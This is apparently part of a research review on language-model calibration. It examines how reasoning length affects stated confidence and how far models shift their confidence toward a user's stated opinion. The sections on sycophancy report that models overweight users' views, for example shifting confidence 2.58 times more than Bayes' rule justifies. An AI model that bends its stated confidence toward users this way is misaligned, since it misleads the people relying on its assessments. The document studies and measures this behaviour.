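None of the studies in this section applied user pressure. All but one measured the model's stated confidence in its own answers.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

The broadest evidence in favor of reasoning still comes from Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy can't fully explain this, because one reasoning model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its ordinary counterpart on their harder set of factual questions (0.209 against 0.246), despite being 7 points less accurate.

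Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in how they reason. Qwen3 seems to be an exception because users can switch its thinking mode on and off, and its reported ECE on trivia questions was 0.063 with thinking and 0.207 without. But the published results for Qwen3 with thinking are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, on every set of questions, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake. That error would affect six of the 36 comparisons.

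In a better check that used only ordinary models, Yoon and colleagues showed the models three traces in which a reasoning model explored alternatives and corrected itself, then asked them new questions. GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.0%. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 with no change in accuracy. Yoon and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the improvement came from how the models reasoned.

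Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) obtained less consistent results in *Thinking Out Loud*. One of their model pairs, Qwen2.5-32B and a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces, was also in the study by Yoon and colleagues. The table combines the two studies' results for this pair.

| Questions | Study | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
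| AIME (competition mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | 9.7% | 65.7% | 0.752 | 0.240 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Zeng and colleagues | 39.4% | 62.6% | 0.411 | 0.217 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yoon and colleagues | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (factual) | Yoon and colleagues | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| FreshQA (factual) | Zeng and colleagues | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
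| SimpleQA (factual, very hard) | Zeng and colleagues | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 |

The reasoning model was far more accurate in mathematics and science, and that higher accuracy alone would have reduced its overconfidence. On the four factual sets, the two models were about equally accurate, but the reasoning model was better calibrated on two and worse on the other two.

This may be partly because the ordinary model often declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA it left 2,492 questions unattempted, against 76 for the reasoning model, and Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only from attempted questions. But on the questions both models attempted, the reasoning model was still slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.640 against 0.591. The prompts also differed. Yoon and colleagues had this reasoning model assess its confidence at the end of each trace, although without that passage its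 ECE on trivia was still only 0.063. The remaining difference may come from the questions, since the reasoning model did worse on the two sets with the lowest accuracy.

Much larger models did not show this reversal. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.324, compared with 0.515 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, though R1 was also more accurate (29.7% versus 21.4%).

### Long traces and hard questions

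Zeng and colleagues also compared long and short traces from the same model on science questions. Longer traces had lower accuracy and stated confidence, and confidence dropped most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. ECE stayed roughly level up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly in the smaller models, apparently because their confidence did not fall far enough to match their accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that models may detect when they are failing. The result is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning lowered accuracy or confidence, because the longer traces probably came from harder questions. A user could still treat an unusually long trace as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

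In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every correct solution to a problem, such as every course timetable without conflicts or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. They compared stated confidence with recall, the share of all correct solutions that the model found. With short reasoning, expected calibration error on timetables was above 0.78 in all three model families. It was lower with long reasoning in every family, falling below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini but staying above 0.56 for the open models. Only the Qwen comparison used the same model with thinking switched on and off. The other two compared different models (DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini with o4-mini), so, as in other comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models, the improvement may not be due to longer reasoning alone.

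Among long traces, stated confidence fell as length increased. Problem difficulty could again explain this, but Guan and colleagues also interrupted traces on the same problem after different numbers of rounds of reflection. With more rounds, recall rose and confidence fell. This may be partly due to the task, since each new solution shows that the earlier list was incomplete and gives the model a reason to doubt that the current one is complete. Questions with a single answer don't regularly provide this kind of evidence.

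Using recall may also overstate the models' overconfidence. On the subset problems, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning found 21% of the solutions and had an ECE of 0.68. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and recall, so mean confidence was at most about 90%. Of the solutions the model listed, 86% were correct. If the model was rating whether its listed solutions were correct, not whether the list was complete, its confidence was nearly right.

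### Larger budgets on the same questions

Giving a model different reasoning budgets for the same questions keeps difficulty constant. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and concluded that longer reasoning makes overconfidence worse. They used 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which scientists had labeled with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked the model to predict the hidden labels. The researchers coded the labels from 0 to 3 and called the model overconfident when its average prediction was above the scientists' average.

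Overconfidence by this measure rose from 6% to 21.3% as the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues repeated the test with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of the strength of evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer. In that test, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget grew from 0 to 320 tokens.

Lacombe and colleagues found that, with more reasoning, the model overrated the evidence for scientific claims. This differs from overconfidence in the earlier sections, where a model is too sure of its own answers. Suppose scientists have medium confidence in a statement and the model predicts "high", but would give its prediction only a 40% chance of being correct. The model has overestimated the scientists' confidence, yet 40% may be a well-calibrated estimate of its own accuracy. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask for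 that estimate, so it would take a separate test to find out whether the model also becomes too sure of its own answers.

The trend may not continue at larger budgets either. The quoted overconfidence figures cover only budgets below 2% of the 24,576-token maximum, and accuracy did not change steadily over the full range. On the climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with at most 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each of these figures has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the early improvement could be due to chance. On the carcinogen ratings, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% once the model reasoned at all, and was 62.2% at the maximum budget.

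Web search helped far more than reasoning, raising the model's best accuracy on the climate statements from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to information limits performance more than reasoning does. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because a search could turn up the original IPCC sentence with its label. Their inference is still plausible, since a model can't work out by reasoning alone what a group of scientists decided.

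*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how confident o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet said they were in their own answers at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. Averaged over both models and five question sets, accuracy and calibration improved with more reasoning. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5% from the low to the high budget. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more.

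They then looked only at questions that a model answered wrongly at every budget. From low to high, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. Because accuracy is zero in every confidence group, ECE is simply mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{confidence}_m\bigr| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i.$$

On average, o3-mini's confidence in these wrong answers therefore rose by 7 points. Mei and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper reasoning reinforces mistakes. They compare it with research finding that people tend to become more confident with more time to think, even when their answers don't change.

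But confidence in persistent errors can also rise in a model that stays perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model with a low reasoning budget gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence in every answer. With a high budget, it gets those 70 and 10 more right, and states 80% confidence in every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated at both budgets, but its confidence on the 20 questions it gets wrong at both budgets has risen from 70% to 80%, so ECE calculated on those questions alone has risen by 10 points. The model can't lower its confidence only on its mistakes unless it can distinguish them from its correct answers.

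The SimpleQA result is better evidence of inflated confidence, because it includes both right and wrong answers and accuracy barely changed. But it comes from one set of questions and averages two models from early 2025. In the version published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that on hard problems the model's word probabilities concentrate on the most likely continuation, which raises confidence without raising accuracy. They did not test this explanation, which would require access to those probabilities.

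### Asking a model to review its trace

If a reasoning trace raises confidence because it presents only one side, a reader who looks for flaws in it should be less confident. Mei and colleagues tested this by giving a finished trace to a fresh copy of the same model, which rated its confidence in the original answer but could not change the answer. In one example, a model dated an artist's commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The fresh copy identified the trace's reliance on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered the confidence to 20%.

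Neutrally asking the models to reconsider their confidence slightly increased average expected calibration error, while asking them to find flaws reduced it. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude became more overconfident after reviewing its reasoning traces, and the share of its answers at 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

Zeng and colleagues tried something similar to the neutral request, asking for a confidence rating in a second turn of the same conversation. For DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA, ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551. So reconsidering an answer does not reliably make a model more cautious, and can make it less cautious on very hard factual questions.

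Even the reviews that reduced ECE may not have identified the errors. Asking a model to find flaws could lower its confidence in every answer by a similar amount, which would reduce ECE in an overconfident model without improving discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, the harshest review slightly increased ECE, as expected from such a general reduction in confidence. Mei and colleagues reported only calibration measures, not AUROC, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

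### How confidence changes within a trace

Yoon and colleagues tracked confidence during reasoning by cutting traces off at every 10% of their length, from 0% to 100%, and asking for an answer and a confidence level at each point. They used factual questions, on which accuracy changed little as the traces went on. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily. The ordinary models, whose traces were much shorter, showed no consistent improvement, and on one set of questions they had their best Brier scores before any reasoning.

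In one trace, a reasoning model kept the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", throughout, but the reasons for confidence in it changed as the model reasoned. Confidence rose when the model recalled that Cleisthenes created a council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles as an alternative, and rose again after it ruled Pericles out.

Yoon and colleagues then tested which parts of a trace mattered. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite traces from the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B to remove either expressions of uncertainty or everything that did not directly support the final answer. With each edited trace, they asked the Qwen model again for its answer and confidence. The table gives the results for trivia questions.

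| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the closing assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of uncertainty | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Only text that supports the answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Keeping only the supporting text nearly quadrupled ECE and left accuracy almost unchanged. The resulting confidence was about as badly calibrated as confidence stated with no trace. The model had reached the same answers in both cases, but the edited traces no longer contained the alternatives it had considered or the steps it had retracted. A trace that argues for a motivated conclusion may leave out the same things.

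Removing expressions of uncertainty, by contrast, made the model more overconfident, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers better than before. It almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and its answers at 95% were usually right. Words like "maybe" therefore affect how much confidence the model states, but it can still tell right answers from wrong ones without them.

These edits changed the content of the traces as well as shortening them, and they were tested on one model. But shortening the traces made overconfidence worse, which is hard to explain if length itself inflates confidence. Yoon and colleagues also lengthened traces by appending "Wait," so that the model would continue. This did not clearly improve calibration further, and they conclude that the quality of reasoning probably matters more than its quantity.

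### The commitment model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism by which longer reasoning could raise confidence without raising accuracy. They call it the commitment model, and it has three stages:

1. The language model settles on an early hypothesis, $h_0$, about the answer.
2. It writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each new token depends on the question, on $h_0$ and on the text so far.
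3. It states an answer and a confidence level based on everything it has written.

In the exchange about 91, the early hypothesis would be "prime". The tests of 2, 3 and 5 would then support it, and the 90% would reflect how well the text hangs together. Hiremath and Hiremath measure this consistency as the share of the first $t$ tokens that support the hypothesis:

$$C_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\text{token } i \text{ supports } h_0].$$

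Let $C_t$ be the share of the reasoning trace so far that supports $h_0$, the answer the model chose at the start. Stated confidence is $g(C_t)$, where $g$ never decreases as $C_t$ rises. The argument is that a model committed to $h_0$ writes more and more text in its favor, so the expected share and stated confidence both grow with the length of the trace. Accuracy stays the same because it depends only on $h_0$.

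The argument assumes much of its conclusion, because accuracy stays the same only under the assumption that nothing after the first stage can change the answer. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models revise their hypotheses. The assumption also conflicts with the pattern they want to explain, in which calibration first improves with more reasoning and then gets worse. If accuracy is fixed and confidence can only rise, calibration can improve only if the model starts out underconfident.

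Commitment doesn't imply that the share of supporting text will grow, either. Suppose commitment makes each token 80% likely to support the hypothesis, up from 50%. The expected share is then 80% after 10 tokens or 1,000. For it to grow, later tokens must be more likely to support the hypothesis than earlier ones. Hiremath and Hiremath assume this in their appendix, reasoning that supportive text makes further supportive text more likely. That may be true of some traces, but in the trace about Cleisthenes the model raised an objection partway through.

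Expected confidence can fall even when the expected share of supportive text grows. Suppose a model states 95% confidence when at least 90% of its text supports the hypothesis, and 50% otherwise. If the first token has a 60% chance of being supportive, expected confidence after that token is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. If each later token independently has a 70% chance, the share in a long trace will settle close to 70%, so the model will almost always state 50%. The expected share rises from 60% to nearly 70%, while expected confidence falls from 77% to about 50%. The proof therefore needs a further condition, for example that confidence increases linearly with the share.

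Longer reasoning could also raise confidence without these assumptions if the model responds to the amount of support instead of the share, as if each supporting step were new evidence. Suppose it starts at even odds, multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each supporting step, and divides them by 1.2 for each opposing step. Its confidence is then 75% with 8 supporting steps out of 10 and 90% with 16 out of 20, although the share is the same. This increase would be a mistake if all the steps came from the same initial guess, because they would then add little evidence. No study in this section tested whether models respond to support in this way.

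The third stage has better support. When Yoon and colleagues removed the text that didn't support the answer, the model became more overconfident while its accuracy barely changed. This is consistent with confidence depending partly on the share of supporting text, but it doesn't show that the share grows as a trace gets longer.

Hiremath and Hiremath tested their account on 47 questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a frog starts at the foot of a wall 10 meters high, gains 3 meters every day and loses 2 of them overnight, and the model must work out how many days it needs to reach the top. The tempting answer is 10, but the correct answer is 8 because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day, before it can slide back. They used instructions to vary how much the models reasoned, and ran each question three times. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small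 open model from Meta. Mean confidence was calculated by adding the gap to accuracy.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Solve step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check them | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

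They conclude from the ECE column that calibration was worst with a little reasoning. These ECE values can't be right if they come from the same answers as the gaps, because ECE is never smaller than the gap:

$$|\text{gap}| = \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\bigl(\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr)\Bigr| \le \text{ECE}.$$

With a gap of 49.3 points, ECE must be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value. All four reported ECE values are below the minimum their gaps allow.

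The other columns, which are consistent with each other, instead show that the model was less overconfident with any amount of reasoning than with none. It was almost certain of its answers whether or not it reasoned. Reasoning raised its mean confidence by about 3 points and its accuracy by 19 to 28 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger in the step-by-step condition than in the conditions on either side of it, mostly because accuracy was lower.

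Even these results are weak evidence. The researchers could use only 574 of 1,368 responses from the two models they tested, because the rest lacked a readable answer or confidence number. They point out that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure, which would make it look more confident than it is in the remaining responses. They tested the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning.

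They also propose stopping a model's reasoning once its stated confidence exceeds a separate estimate of its accuracy by some margin, such as 10 points. The estimate could be based on how often sampled answers agree. They did not test this rule, and they note that it would fail when all the samples give the same wrong answer.

### What would isolate the effect of length

Most of these results are consistent with calibration depending on what the extra reasoning adds. On GPQA and the trap questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy, bringing it closer to a confidence that was already high. On the trivia questions, accuracy hardly changed, but the model considered alternatives that gave it better grounds for its confidence. When a model thinks longer about an obscure fact it doesn't know, it may gain neither accuracy nor better grounds for confidence. Its confidence could still rise, as seems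 to have happened on SimpleQA with larger reasoning budgets.

This account doesn't explain why the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B was better calibrated than the ordinary version on two sets of factual questions and worse on two others. It also rests on studies that changed the length and content of the reasoning together. Hiremath and Hiremath's most demanding instruction, for example, told the model to try several approaches and check its work, which would probably affect confidence even in a short trace.

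An experiment could separate the effects of length and content by starting with partial traces that have already reached a provisional answer. The experimenter would continue each trace in four ways, using short and long passages that only support the answer and short and long passages that also weigh alternatives. Each long passage would have the same balance of support and doubt as its short counterpart. The model would then state its confidence in the provisional answer without changing that answer.

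Accuracy is then the same in all four versions, so any change in the overconfidence gap comes from confidence. If confidence is higher after both kinds of long passage, length itself raises confidence. If it is higher only after the long supporting passage, the model is responding to accumulated support, as in the version of the commitment model that counts supporting steps. If confidence depends only on the kind of passage, length has no effect.

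The continuations would be partly artificial, so a second experiment should use traces that the model writes freely. The experimenter would assign token budgets at random and compare answers by assigned budget, not by tokens used, because the model would use more tokens on harder questions. Accuracy can change in this version, so it needs many questions. If one answer in ten switches between right and wrong when the budget changes, those switches alone give the measured change in accuracy a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 1,000 questions and nearly 5 with 47.

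## How far a user's opinion should change stated confidence

In the exchange about 91, the user's remark was weak evidence about the number. If people who say they are pretty sure a number is prime are right more often than chance, the model should consider it a little more likely that 91 is prime after hearing the remark. A model that becomes more confident in a user's view is therefore not necessarily sycophantic. Measuring how much of the change is excessive requires a standard for how far confidence should have moved.

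### Applying Bayes' rule to an opinion

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A 70% and B 30%. A user says the answer is B. Users who offer opinions on such questions are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each answer by the chance that the user would say B if that answer were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

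$$P(A \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.28}{0.46} \approx 0.61.$$

The model should still answer A, but its confidence should fall from 70% to about 61%. An experiment that counted only changed answers would miss this change.

The size of a shift is easier to judge in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. An independent opinion from a user who is right a fraction $r$ of the time adds $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$ to the log-odds of the answer the user favors, whatever the model believed before. For $r = 0.6$, the increase is 0.41.

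| | Probability of B | Log-odds of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opinion | 30% | −0.85 |
| After the opinion, by Bayes' rule | 39% | −0.44 |
| After the opinion, in an overreacting model | 90% | 2.20 |

The overreacting model changed its stated confidence by about 2.6 units too much. The 90% it states would be correct only if such users were right about 95% of the time.

When the model has strong evidence of its own, the same opinion should hardly change its confidence. A model that has found that 91 = 7 × 13 and is 99.9% sure that 91 is not prime should lower its confidence only to about 99.85% when a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees.

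A user's opinion can be stronger evidence when there are more options. With four options, if users are right 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly, a user would say B about 13% of the time when A is correct. The opinion then multiplies the odds of B against A by 4.5, compared with 1.5 when there are only two options. But if every mistaken user chooses B because it is so tempting, the factor is 1.5 even with four options.

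The calculation also assumes that whether the model is right is independent of whether the user is right, so in the two-answer example both are right on 42% of questions (0.7 × 0.6). Suppose instead that they rely on similar sources and are both right on 50%. Then only the user is right on 10% of questions, and only the model is right on 20%. When they disagree, A has a probability of 67%, so the user's opinion should lower the model's confidence by 3 points instead of 9.

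Over a long conversation, a user's opinion can stop being independent of the model's replies. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who states a hypothesis to a chatbot and gets back examples chosen to fit it. Even a perfectly rational user who mistakes these examples for independent evidence will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. If the user then repeats the opinion more firmly, the model shouldn't treat the extra firmness as new evidence, because it came from the model's own replies.

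### How reliable a model should assume a user to be

A model rarely has evidence of how often a user is right, so any update rests on an assumption. Users are usually more reliable than the model about their own symptoms or what happened when they ran their code. A user who asks a trivia question may know little about the answer. Without other clues, it is reasonable to treat a user's opinion as somewhat better than chance, but not as 95% accurate, the level needed to justify the overreaction above.

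Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that an update should be judged by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is correct. They added wrong suggestions to multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly. The models followed users more often than neutral third parties, but less often than sources that seemed credible, such as experts. When a prompt stated how often a source had been right before, the models followed that source more often as the figure rose. The study measured changes of answer, not stated confidence.

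The models could have been agreeing with users to please them. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models were giving the opinion too much weight as evidence, more than they were trying to please the user. But training that rewards agreement could also produce a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

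Less deferential models also made less use of good advice. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus may have adopted fewer suggestions because it was more confident in its original answers. But instructions warning a model against deferring to users also made it follow reliable sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated across models and instructions.

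Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with Bayes' rule. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it another language model's answer, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Gemma answered without a reasoning trace, and they measured its confidence using calibrated token probabilities.

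On such a two-way question, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. The table compares that rule with the confidence above which Gemma kept its answer more than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

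Advice that is right 50% of the time on a question with two possible answers contains no information, yet Gemma usually followed it unless its confidence was above 77%. Across all accuracy levels, advice that disagreed with Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as was justified by Bayes' rule, while advice that agreed changed it about 1.1 times as much.

These figures come from trials in which the researchers hid Gemma's first answer. When Gemma could see that answer, as it could in an ordinary conversation, it changed its answer after opposing advice in 39% of trials, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. Its final confidence in the first answer averaged 9 points too high when that answer was visible, rather than 30 points too low. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence by more than enough to offset its overreaction to opposing advice.

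### How the choice of suggestions affects measured calibration

An experimenter who plants suggestions also decides how often they are right. Models D and E, which adopted every suggestion at 80% confidence, would have an overconfidence gap of 80 points if all the suggestions were wrong, and no gap if 80% were right.

Even a model that updates correctly can look badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly and states 70% confidence in each answer. If it applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that users are right 60% of the time, its confidence rises to 78% when the user agrees and falls to 61% when the user disagrees, and it never changes an answer.

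| Suggestions that are correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as the model assumes | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.60 |
| None | 70% | 66% | 0.51 | 0 |
| All | 70% | 73% | 0.34 | 1.00 |

If 60% of the user's suggestions are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated and the suggestions help it separate right answers from wrong ones. If none are correct, the user agrees with all of the model's wrong answers and none of its right ones. This makes the model more confident in each of its mistakes than in any of its correct answers, so AUROC, the measure of discrimination, falls to zero. Mean confidence barely changes across the three experiments, and the overconfidence gap stays within 4 points of zero.

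Testing a model with only wrong suggestions can measure how much accuracy it loses when a user is mistaken. It shows that the model's response was unreasonable only if the model changed its answer or confidence more than any plausible level of user reliability would justify. A fairer test of calibration would mix correct and incorrect suggestions, report the proportions, and vary them or tell the model how reliable the source is.

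### How BASIL measures excess updating

Many questions have no answer that an experimenter can check. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025; revised 2026) therefore compares a model's probabilities with one another. The model gives five numbers for an outcome $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$. In the example below, which uses invented values, $X$ is that two negotiators reach a deal and $E$ is that both are willing to compromise.

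- The prior, $P(X)$: how likely is a deal? 40%.
- The evidence, $P(E)$: how likely is it that both will compromise? 35%.
- The posterior, $P(X \mid E)$: how likely is a deal if both will compromise? 75%.
- The likelihood, $P(E \mid X)$: how likely is it that both will compromise if there is a deal? 60%.
- The alternative likelihood, $P(E \mid \neg X)$: how likely is it that both will compromise if there is no deal? 20%.

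The prior and the two likelihoods determine what the posterior should be:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))} = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.12} \approx 0.67.$$

The denominator replaces the model's own estimate of $P(E)$. This model's posterior of 75% is 8 percentage points above the benchmark, so the model has over-updated on the evidence before anyone offers an opinion. Atwell and colleagues then ask the model for its posterior again with an opinion in the prompt.

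| Condition | Prompt, in outline | Stated probability of a deal | Distance from benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Suppose we know that both will compromise | 75% | 8 points |
| Third party's opinion | Emma believes there will be a deal because both will compromise | 78% | 11 points |
| User's opinion | I believe there will be a deal because both will compromise | 88% | 21 points |

Their descriptive measure is the change in log-odds between conditions. From the third party to the user it is

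$$\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} - \ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} \approx 0.73.$$

This is the extra influence the opinion has when it is the user's. Their normative measure is the change in Bayesian error, which is the root mean square distance between the stated posteriors and the benchmark over a set of questions. On this one question, the error is 13 points higher with the user's opinion than with no opinion.

### What BASIL found

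Atwell and colleagues applied the method to three tasks: forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether behavior is socially acceptable in an unnamed country. The country's name served as evidence in the last task, and an OpenAI model wrote the evidence for the other two. Two annotators rated about 77% of the forecasting evidence and 92% of the moral evidence as good quality.

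The table gives results for six models, each asked directly for a probability, with shifts in log-odds. The last two columns show how the user's opinion changed Bayesian error when the model's original posterior was above the benchmark (over-updating) or below it (under-updating).

| Model | Shift from no opinion to third party | Extra shift for the user | Change in error, over-updating | Change in error, under-updating |
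|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.072 | −0.200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.213 | −0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.081 | −0.355 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.068 | −0.168 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.097 | −0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.032 | −0.091 |

All six models changed their stated confidence more in response to the user's opinion than to a third party's, but the size of the difference varied widely. The extra shift alone would raise confidence from 50% to 65% in Llama 3.2 3B and to just under 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question five times, the extra shifts were 0.523 for Llama and 0.115 for Claude.

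The changes in error are hard to interpret because they depend on where the posterior starts. If it starts above the benchmark, an opinion that pushes it higher must increase its distance from the benchmark. If it starts below, the same push reduces the distance unless the posterior ends up well past the benchmark. Atwell and colleagues regard this reduction as one bias happening to mask another rather than as better reasoning. Across all questions, error rose in some models and fell in others, by at most 0.06.

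### Recalibrating and retraining the models

Atwell and colleagues tried to reduce Bayesian error without retraining the models. They used isotonic regression, which maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies without changing their order, to fit each model's priors to the true outcomes. They then multiplied the odds of each stated posterior by the same factor by which this adjustment had changed the odds of its prior. Bayesian error rose when they adjusted only the priors and fell when they adjusted the posteriors too.

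The reduction does not mean that the models updated more rationally. The benchmark's odds are proportional to the prior odds, so the adjustment multiplies the odds of the stated posterior and the benchmark by the same factor. Unless a probability is 0 or 1, the difference between them in log-odds stays the same. In the negotiation example, lowering the prior from 40% to 25% moves the stated posterior from 75% to 60% and the benchmark from 67% to 50%. The log-odds difference stays at 0.41, although the difference in percentage points grows from 8 to 10.

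They also fine-tuned the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. BayesSFT trained it to repeat its 600 most consistent posteriors, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. BayesDPO trained it to prefer whichever of two possible posteriors was closer to the benchmark. Both methods reduced Bayesian error.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Shift from no opinion to third party | Extra shift for the user | Total shift |
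|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

BayesSFT nearly eliminated the extra shift for a user's opinion, but mostly by making the model shift much more for third parties' opinions. With five samples per question, its total shift rose from 0.505 to 0.774, while BayesDPO's fell to 0.344. The evidence for BayesDPO is also more secure, because *BASIL* reports BayesSFT's total shift as 0.776 in the main results but 0.030 in an appendix. Training a model to state the same posterior with and without an opinion also has the drawback that Shapira and colleagues found, since some opinions deserve weight.

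### What the BASIL benchmark leaves out

Atwell and colleagues accept that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, but they give it no weight in their benchmark, $P^*$, which is the same in all three conditions. If users were right 60% of the time, independently of the model, the benchmark in the negotiation example should rise from 67% to 75% when the user predicts a deal. The model's 88% would then be 13 points too high instead of 21.

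This could change how real results are interpreted. GPT-4o mini's total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion averaged 0.398, close to the 0.41 that a user with 60% reliability would warrant. The benchmark is partly defensible because the user gives a reason that the model already knows ("because both will compromise"). An opinion based only on that reason contains no new facts, although it may still reflect useful judgment about what the reason implies. Experimenters could avoid this choice by also asking the model how likely the user would be to predict $X$ if $X$ were true and if it were false. They could then use Bayes' rule to account for the opinion, and check separately whether those two probabilities were realistic.

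The comparison between user and third party avoids some of this difficulty, but it assumes the two are equally reliable. BASIL identifies the third party only by a common first name, such as Emma. A user may have seen more of the situation than Emma has, and a user who reports Emma's opinion without endorsing it may doubt it. If third parties were right 55% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5's extra shift toward the user's opinion would be appropriate for users who were right 57% of the time. For Llama 3.2 3B, users would have to be right 70% of the time, which is harder to believe when the model knows nothing more about them.

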